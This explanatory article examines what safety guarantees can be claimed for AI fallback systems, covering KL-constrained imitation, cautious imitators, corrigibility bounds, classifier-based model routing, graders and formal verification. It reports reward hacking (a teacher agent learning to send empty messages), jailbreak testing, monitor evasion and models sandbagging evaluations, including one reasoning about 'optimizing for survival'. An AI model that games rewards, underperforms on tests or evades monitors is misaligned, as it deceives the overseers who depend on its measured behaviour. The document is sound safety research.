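Limiting *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event, would be worse than limiting KL divergence. The only actions that would become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the base policy were a perfect copy.

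### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's replies and served as the base policy. After each reply, another network rated how positive the student sounded from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The agent's design limited its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

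The agent, playing a teacher, learned to send empty messages. An empty message often drew an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The first few empty messages used most of the KL divergence from Mixtral that the agent was allowed. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to more empty messages, so sending them added little divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and more reward.

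In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the untrained Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of cases and above the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat teacher above the 20-nat teacher in 82.3%.

A policy that always behaves in a certain way can stay within 10 nats of Mixtral, the learned copy, only if Mixtral behaves that way at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that teachers in real conversations ignore their students that often, so the agent was probably more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. This conclusion rests on their judgement about the training data, because they could not measure the agent's divergence from human behaviour.

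Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total divergence allowed, which halved the average divergence per token. The teacher allowed 10 nats stayed silent about as often as before, and the one allowed 20 nats did so more often. A low divergence per token therefore gives little assurance in long conversations, and they advise developers to track the total.

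The experiment supports only part of the theory. In the theorem, the agent's behavior is simple because it earns a high reward. Silence was simple and earned a high reward, but the reward wasn't what made it simple. The agent also didn't wait for an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues say that Mixtral and their training method were too weak to show the full effect.

### Which policy the penalty refers to

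Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty relative to a base model. This usual penalty is weaker than the strict limit in their experiment. They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but either it stopped constraining the agent once the agent found a rewarding strategy, or the agent never learned anything.

Training methods also apply the penalty in different ways. Direct preference optimisation (2023) has no separate penalty term, but *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* describes its objective as an implicit penalty. Trust region policy optimisation limits how far each update may move the policy from the previous version. This makes training stable but doesn't keep the policy close to where it started. If each update may move the policy by 1 nat, a one-in-a-billion action can rise to 5.9% after the first update,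 58% after the second and 100% after the third.

To claim a relative guarantee for a current model, a developer therefore has to report the finished model's total divergence from a fixed base policy. Training with a KL penalty isn't enough, and a method without one provides no such guarantee.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the copy with a more cautious imitator, developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator also weighs many hypotheses about how a person behaves, but it gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it, instead of averaging their predictions. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the person chooses the action instead.

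A hypothesis counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. A smaller α makes the imitator consider more hypotheses, so it is more cautious and asks more often.

In a simulation, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million hypotheses about how the human agent chose. After 1,000 steps, the leading hypotheses gave one choice probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44. The imitator used the lowest, 0.11, and the true value was 0.22. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

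This caution restores the guarantee. If the person's true policy is among the leading hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Every ratio in the KL formula is then at least as large as it would be with the person's own probabilities, so

KL(main‖imitator) ≥ KL(main‖person).

A main policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. In the coin example, the hypothesis "always tails" gives heads a probability of zero, so the imitator does too, and the main policy is never allowed to produce heads. The true policy stays among the leading hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is its prior weight. If *w* is one in a million, setting α to 10⁻⁸ makes this probability at least 99%.

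#### What the repair costs

The true policy has to be among the hypotheses from the start. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because any model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They think a good approximation may be enough but haven't proved it.

The imitator also requires far too much computation, and nobody has a practical version for language models. A group of networks could stand in for the leading hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. Networks with similar training tend to share errors, and if every network in the group gives heads a probability of 1%, the cautious imitator does too.

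Someone must also remain available to answer the imitator's questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks less and less often, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum even over infinite time. But the proven limit on this sum is extremely loose. For the travel agency, it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all hypotheses start with equal weight, while the imitator asked 487 times. They also prove that events that are extremely unlikely when the person acts stay unlikely when the imitator acts. With the travel agency's numbers, this result is informative only for events with a probability below about *e* to the power of −6 × 10¹⁹. The KL guarantee doesn't depend on either limit.

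The main policy must be able to stop when the imitator allows no action. A chatbot can wait for an answer, but a car at full speed would still need a fallback until the answer arrives. Staying close to human behaviour also limits how far the main policy can surpass it. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman" performance at best.

Other methods have the agent ask for help, but under different assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. This resembles the smoothness assumption behind the coverage certificate, and it requires a measure of similarity that reflects danger. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses unprecedented events more directly. Its agent treats hugely negative rewards as possible, although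 they never occur. After a long run of high rewards, the agent avoids novel schemes because it has much to lose, and it lets a trusted mentor be the first to cause any simple event.

### When the objective itself is learned

A guarantee can also be based on safety rules instead of a trusted policy. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) considers *corrigible* agents, which accept correction and shutdown. The agent's objective is a weighted sum of five scores: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The gaps between the weights are large enough that success at the task can't make up for breaking a safety rule.

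In practice, networks would have to learn these scores. Nayebi bounds the resulting risk for a single decision as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent acts without approval with probability *P*. Replacing each of those actions with waiting would raise the true objective by at least *P* · Δ₁, where Δ₁ is a margin that the weights determine.
2. If the agent is within ε_ctrl of the best score on its learned objective, and that objective is never wrong by more than ε_model, no change of behaviour can raise the true objective by more than ε_ctrl + 2ε_model.
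3. *P* is therefore at most (ε_ctrl + 2ε_model)/Δ₁.

The same argument works for lies and irreversible effects, with margins Δ₂ and Δ₃. Nayebi's version has a slightly larger error term, ε = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model, and adds up the three risks:

P(violation) ≤ ε · (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

If all three margins are 1 and ε is 0.001, the agent breaks a rule in at most 0.3% of decisions. This agent asks for approval before every action, so it relies on people being available, as the cautious imitator does.

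The extension to many decisions is much weaker. It requires each margin to exceed 2*B*γ/(1−γ), where *B* is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one's. The margin Δ₃ can't exceed the fourth-largest weight, and *B* is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with such a small γ almost ignores the future. The bound also contains a factor that grows with the number of decisions, and for ten decisions and such a small γ, this factor exceeds 400 million.

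#### Over which cases is the error measured?

Nayebi's abstract describes the scores as learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average over some distribution of cases. But the theorems assume that the error stays within ε_model in *every* possible history. This requirement is as strict as the one on the tolerated error in control.

A low average error is not enough, because a mean-squared error of 10⁻⁴ on test conversations is compatible with an error of 1 in one conversation out of 10,000. The agent trains to maximise the learned scores, so it tends to find the conversations where they are too high. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning task of data coverage and generalisation, but that task caused most of the difficulty in the earlier sections.

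The single-decision proof would also work with a weaker assumption. It uses the error only to compare the agent's average score with that of the same agent with each violation replaced by a safe action, so the average error only needs to be small on the histories that these two policies produce. If the mean-squared error on both sets of histories is at most *m*, the average error on each is at most √*m*, which can replace ε_model. For example, if *m* = 10⁻⁴, the average error is at most 0.01. The developer can collect the agent's histories only after training it, and needs true scores for both sets, including for any lies that the learned score missed. As with tests on recorded handovers, the developer has to repeat the measurement after further training.

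## What can be claimed for a language model used as the trusted fallback?

Language models already serve as fallbacks in widely used products. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 together with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that screen for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers the requests they flag. Fable 5 is the main policy, the classifiers are the switch and Opus 4.8 is the fallback. All three are trained networks, and none has a proof of correctness.

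### Fallbacks in current products

Anthropic trusts its fallback because it can do less damage, whereas engineers trust the F-16's pull-up manoeuvre because it can rescue the aircraft. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Opus 5, which later took over the biology requests, lacks Fable 5's biological capability and can't help a malicious user as much. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Unlike in control, the classifiers guard mainly against users who want to misuse the main policy, and much less against the main policy itself.

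The model that answers a flagged request depends on the topic. The table lists these models, combining information from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Hacking | Biology | Building frontier language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | an Opus model |
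| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | no fallback | no fallback |

Opus 5 is a trusted fallback for biology requests but an untrusted main policy for hacking requests. So a model is trusted for a particular kind of request, and it can lose that status after new capability tests.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, developers can name up to three fallback models. If all of them decline, or the fallback is overloaded, the user gets the refusal. After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the fallback for about an hour. This is meant to spare developers the cost of attempts that the classifier would predictably stop again, whereas the delivery robot in the first section stays under its fallback for a minimum time for the sake of stability.

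OpenAI similarly sends some high-risk traffic for its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to less capable models. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, identifies the fallback model as GPT-5.2. In other cases, OpenAI may return no answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes error messages and suspended access for suspicious traffic from other companies' software. Under OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a response may continue after an extra check or never appear.

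Users can't always tell that a handover has happened. Fortune (2026) reports that at launch Fable 5 silently downgraded some requests about AI development, which Anthropic had disclosed in a 319-page safety document. AI researchers protested, and the company promised more transparency. According to its later help pages, every switch comes with a notice and a label. These help safety researchers as well as customers, because outsiders can study only the handovers they can see.

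Anthropic's launch announcement reports test results for the switch but gives no failure probability for the fallback. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request) in over 1,000 hours, while the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. That aim is reasonable, but the evidence is a record of what happened in tests, which is the weakest of the four kinds of "guarantee" in the first section.

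A claim of inability also has a gap that a claim of correctness doesn't, because testing the fallback alone would not reveal what it can do together with the main policy. Attackers may split a dangerous project into steps that each look harmless, which OpenAI lists as an under-studied risk. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that attackers can do this across several models, giving each step to the model best suited to it. A user could have the main policy do the hard but innocent-looking steps and the fallback do the rest.

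### What the control results need

The Simplex induction depends on predicting what an action will do. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) traces this requirement to early control theory, in which a controller requires a known system and sufficient feedback. The paper concludes that nobody can design adequate limits in advance if the context changes or the system's scope of action is open. A chatbot affects the world through its readers, and no simulator predicts what a reader will do with an answer. Safe sets, recursive feasibility and the induction therefore don't apply to open conversation.

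Run-time checks carry over in part to a language model, because a system can inspect an answer before anyone uses it, as in Sha's sorting example. If the answer is a formal mathematical proof, a proof checker can accept or reject it, however unreliable the fallback is. The same is true of a program that comes with a complete specification and a proof that the program meets it. Most code changes have neither. Manheim and Homewood doubt that even a person watching such changes in real time provides meaningful oversight, since the developers themselves often don't understand the effects.

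The bounds on approximation error need a correct policy to compare with. An MPC planner gives a definite answer in every state, but people disagree about whether a question about viruses is dangerous. OpenAI counts such disagreements between experts among its remaining risks. If two careful experts disagree on 5% of cases, no model can agree with both on more than 95%. A developer has to choose whose judgement counts, or take a vote, before measuring a model's error.

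The tolerated error η is harder to apply to a language model. It works for a drone because a slightly wrong thrust leads to a slightly wrong position. In language, the word "not" can reverse an instruction, and one wrong character can open a program to attack. A coverage certificate is even less practical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to its neighbours. A developer can still count how many whole answers fail, so the only claim left is a violation probability.

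A chatbot can stop more easily than most machines because it can refuse to answer, although a refusal can hurt someone who urgently needs the answer. Stopping is harder for an agent that acts on computers. If it stops halfway through moving a company's database, it may leave the database damaged. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to compare each proposed action with the approved scope, and to "fail closed when review is unavailable". Failing closed is safe only if the agent is at a point where doing nothing causes no harm. A useful design rule, based on the idea behind recursive feasibility, is that an agent should begin only operations that it can finish or reverse without the main policy. Database transactions already allow this, because their changes either all take effect or all disappear, but a sent email cannot be reversed.

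The binomial bounds need nothing from physics, only independent test cases from the distribution that the fallback will face. That distribution is hard to pin down:

- *Calls are rare.* At launch, Fable 5's classifiers intervened in less than 5% of sessions. By the formula ε/*q*, a failure rate of 0.1% certified on sessions in general would still allow the fallback to fail in 2% or more of the sessions that it has to handle.
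- *The main policy writes part of the input.* If a classifier interrupts an answer that is already appearing on the user's screen, the fallback continues from the main policy's unfinished text. A test on fresh requests contains no such cases.
- *The switch changes.* In August 2026 Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Suppose that a fallback failed in 1% of the old calls. If the remaining calls are 15% of those, it may now fail in up to 1/0.15, or 6.7%, of them. The calls that disappeared were mostly harmless, so some increase is likely.
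- *Attackers choose their requests.* They look for the cases in which the system fails and repeat them, like the hostile main policy in the fifth section.

The binomial formula therefore also applies to ordinary traffic under one version of the system. The KL guarantees from the previous section apply too. They don't require a simulator or a safe state, but they do require a trustworthy base policy.

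### A judge that escalates when it is unsure

A language model can also act as the switch, by judging whether the main policy's answer is acceptable. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives such a judge a proven limit on how often it disagrees with people. The judge compares two answers and picks the better one, but only if it is confident enough. Otherwise it passes the pair to a stronger model, and if the strongest model is also unsure, the method returns no verdict.

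To measure confidence, they show the model a few example judgements by different people, ask it to judge as each of those people would, and see how far the simulated judges agree. They then need a threshold for "confident enough", which they set with a sample of pairs that people have already judged:

1. Start with a very strict threshold and look only at the pairs on which the judge is at least that confident.
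2. Count how often the judge disagrees with people on those pairs, and use the binomial formula to compute an upper limit on the true rate.
3. If the limit is below the permitted rate, lower the threshold a little and repeat.
4. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

The stated confidence holds despite repeated testing, which would usually weaken it, because the developer fixes the order of the thresholds in advance and stops at the first failure. The developer can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. For example, if the judge disagrees with people on 30 of 200 confident cases, the developer can certify with 95% confidence that it disagrees with them on at most 20% of such cases.

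On part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4 on its own almost never reached 80% agreement with people. The escalating system guaranteed more than 80% agreement and judged almost 80% of the pairs, even though it used much cheaper models such as Mistral-7B for many of them.

This is a real guarantee for a trained model, and it doesn't require the judge's confidence to be well calibrated. A badly calibrated judge escalates more often. But the guarantee limits only the average disagreement over accepted cases, which is a serious weakness for a safety switch. If 1% of answers are dangerous, a judge that labels every answer safe matches human labels 99% of the time, so certifying at most 1% disagreement would not exclude it. The developer needs a separate limit on disagreement for dangerous answers, which means collecting a few hundred dangerous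 answers similar to those the judge will be given in use.

### Certifying whole conversations

Dangerous answers often come at the end of a conversation in which each message goes a little further than the last. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, certify the risk over such conversations. They build a graph that links questions with similar meanings, and a random walk through it produces a conversation that moves gradually from one question to the next. In some versions the walk also reacts to the model's refusals. They sample conversations, have the answers graded, and compute a confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophic answer.

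For the worst model tested, the lower end of this interval was as high as 70%. A high lower limit shows that a model is *unsafe* under the chosen distribution, and establishing one takes few samples. At 95% confidence, 41 catastrophic conversations out of 50 are enough for a lower limit of about 70%, while 50 conversations without a failure show only that the failure rate is at most 5.8%.

The researchers chose the distribution of test questions. Real users don't walk at random through a graph of alarming questions, and attackers may use questions that aren't in the graph. The method works well for comparing models or rejecting a bad fallback, but a good result is much weaker evidence that the fallback is safe in use.

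### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model that answers a billion requests will receive some that a test of 10,000 did not include. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures in such cases from small tests. A language model's output is partly random, so each request has its own probability *p* of producing a given bad behaviour. If *p* is one in a million, a tester who samples one answer per request will probably see nothing. For a specific harmful text, however, the tester can calculate *p* exactly by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each token.

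The forecast uses the requests with the highest *p*. Jones and colleagues transform each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*),

and find that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, predicts this for many distributions. They fit the line to the top scores in the test and extend it. The highest score expected among *n* requests then rises in proportion to the logarithm of *n*.

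Suppose, for example, that the worst of 1,000 requests has a *p* of one in a million and the worst of 10,000 has a *p* of one in 10,000. Then −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend follows a straight line on log-log axes, −ln *p* falls by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

| Number of requests | Expected *p* of the worst request |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% |
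| 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 1.7% |
| 10 million | 6.5% |

A developer who saw no failure in 10,000 tests would learn from this kind of forecast that some request among ten million will probably make the model fail about once in 15 attempts. Jones and colleagues checked these forecasts for behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and seeking power, on up to a thousand times as many requests as in the test.

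The result is a forecast, not an upper limit with a stated confidence. It assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. An attacker who searches for bad requests will find the worst ones sooner. A developer also has to know which behaviour to look for. Still, for a fallback in ordinary use, the method gives a warning before the first failure, which the binomial bound can't do.

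### When the grader misses failures

All of these methods need someone to decide whether an answer was a failure, and with thousands of answers that is usually another model. Suppose that the grader catches a share *r* of true failures. If the fallback fails at rate *p*, the grader flags failures at rate *r* · *p*. With no flags in *n* tests, the binomial formula limits this product to about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so

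*p* ≤ 3 / (*n* · *r*).

The table shows the limit for 10,000 tests in which the grader flagged nothing.

| Share of failures the grader catches | Limit on the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.030% |
| 70% | 0.043% |
| 30% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0.30% |
| 1% | 3.0% |

A catch rate of 70% is realistic for hard cases. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex catches dangerous content only if both of its stages flag it. A fast classifier flags at least 90% of content about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then looks for dangerous content. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous responses. If the 90% also holds for dangerous prompts, the two stages together catch 70% of them when their misses are independent and 67.8% when they never miss the same prompt.

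If the grader is known to catch 70% of failures, its misses raise the limit only from 0.030% to 0.043%. But developers have to estimate the catch rate, and a grader that caught 70 of 100 planted failures could have a true rate as low as 60%. Allowing a 2.5% risk of error in this estimate and another 2.5% in the test itself raises the limit to 0.061%, which is still useful.

The more serious assumption is that the 70% catch rate holds for the failures this fallback produces. Planted failures tend to be ones that people thought of. If the grader tends to miss the same problems as the fallback, as the similarity between models' errors suggests, its catch rate on the fallback's own failures may be far lower. Attackers can also lower the catch rate on purpose. In 2,151 hours of testing, OpenAI's hired attackers found 132 confirmed cases that the reasoning model had wrongly let through. In a separate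 exercise of 1,375 hours, they found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop one that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. A catch rate from ordinary tests does not apply to traffic that uses such a jailbreak.

Graders also raise false alarms. On the same difficult test set, only 37.1% of the prompts that OpenAI's monitor flagged were dangerous. OpenAI accepts this to miss fewer dangerous prompts, but false alarms make the failure rate harder to certify. Suppose a grader with a catch rate of 70% wrongly flags 50 of 10,000 harmless answers. Counting all 50 as failures gives a valid limit of 0.90%, about twenty times higher than before. If people check the 50 answers and find them all harmless, the limit returns to 0.043%. Human time is therefore best spent reviewing the flagged answers,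 plus a random sample of the others to check the estimated catch rate.

### When the model can recognise a test

Unlike a brake, a language model may detect from clues in the prompt whether it is being tested. If it behaves differently in tests than in deployment, the bounds above can fail completely.

Suppose one model never fails, and a second behaves identically whenever it recognises a test but fails in 10% of all other cases. If the second model recognises every test, both models produce the same test data, so no number of tests and no statistical method can tell them apart. In the terms of the fifth section, the property "this is a test" occurs in every test case and in no real one, so the factor Γ between the test and real distributions is infinite.

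If the model recognises a share *s* of the tests and behaves well in those, its failures appear in testing at only 1 − *s* times their real rate, just as they would with a poor grader. With 10,000 tests, no failures and a perfect grader, the upper limit on the real failure rate is 0.30% if the model recognises 90% of the tests, 3.0% if it recognises 99%, and 30% if it recognises 99.9%. A developer can measure a grader's catch rate by planting failures, but has no comparable way to measure *s*, because it depends on clues that people may miss.

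Current models have some of the necessary abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra broke security and safety rules less often overall than its predecessor. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on biology or chemistry questions even though nobody had given it a reason to. In some cases, the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

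When developers trust a fallback for what it can't do, their evidence comes from capability tests, and a model that performs below its ability on those tests looks safer than it is. Apollo warns that as models get better at sabotaging AI research, safety arguments that rely mainly on inability may weaken. On the other hand, OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than the previous model did. If that trend is general, an older and weaker model is less able to hide anything, which is a good reason to use one as the fallback.

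The best remedy is to grade a random sample of real traffic after the fact instead of staging tests. Because the sample is chosen after the model has responded, the model can't behave differently in the sampled cases. The binomial bound is then valid again for the period the sample covers, apart from grading errors. The drawback is that any failures in the sample have already reached users. OpenAI instead ran Astra on more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks in simulation, where Astra received about half as many serious flags as its predecessor. Failures in a simulation don't harm users, but the model might detect that it is in a simulation.

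### Are formal guarantees attainable?

Some researchers think developers should aim for much more than sampled bounds. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a design with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a proven limit on the probability that it doesn't. The proposal amounts to building the ingredients of the classical induction, which language models lack, in a more general form.

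Its supporters want a capable but untrusted system to write a plan and a proof that the plan is safe, and a small, trustworthy program to check the proof. They don't expect anyone to verify a large network neuron by neuron. This is the run-time check from the sixth section, with a proof in place of a simulation.

When Dalrymple and colleagues proposed their plan, the labour of producing formal proofs was a strong objection to it. Progress in automated mathematics has made that objection much weaker. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models wrote a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

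The world model is a bigger obstacle. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that a proof about a model of the world is only as good as the model. For the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, the model would have to cover human bodies and societies in far more detail than anyone can describe or measure. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help with that, because a proof that a molecule is harmless to a simplified body doesn't show that it is harmless to a real one.

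One reply is that a world model can represent its own uncertainty. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider many hypotheses about how the world works, weighted by how well they fit the evidence. Before each action, the system searches for a plausible hypothesis under which the action is dangerous, and rejects the action if that hypothesis gives too high a probability of harm. They prove that this bounds the harm predicted by the true hypothesis. As with the cautious imitator in the previous section, which uses the same idea, the guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis is among those considered. Nobody can yet carry out the search over a realistic set of hypotheses.

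Manheim and Homewood consider the proposal a serious way to replace improvised limits with provable ones, but still a work in progress. Until it succeeds, they see no way to design reliable controls for a system with an open-ended scope of action, and they cite an argument by Mitchell and colleagues that nobody should build fully autonomous general systems. Zheng and colleagues think formal verification of large models faces severe problems of scale and specification, so they would leave the language model unverified and prove properties of the smaller parts around it. Each part would have a contract stating the assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees about its outputs. If an assumption fails, the part must output "unknown" rather than a guess. They would let a language model draft a contract, but warn against giving it the authority to approve one.

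The most promising use of proofs for a fallback today seems to be showing that it can't take certain actions. Whether it can delete files outside one folder, or send data to an unapproved address, depends on an operating system and a network, which people built and can describe exactly. A proof that it can't do these things would hold for every output it might produce, even if it recognises tests or deceives its grader. The proof would not cover what the fallback persuades a reader to do.
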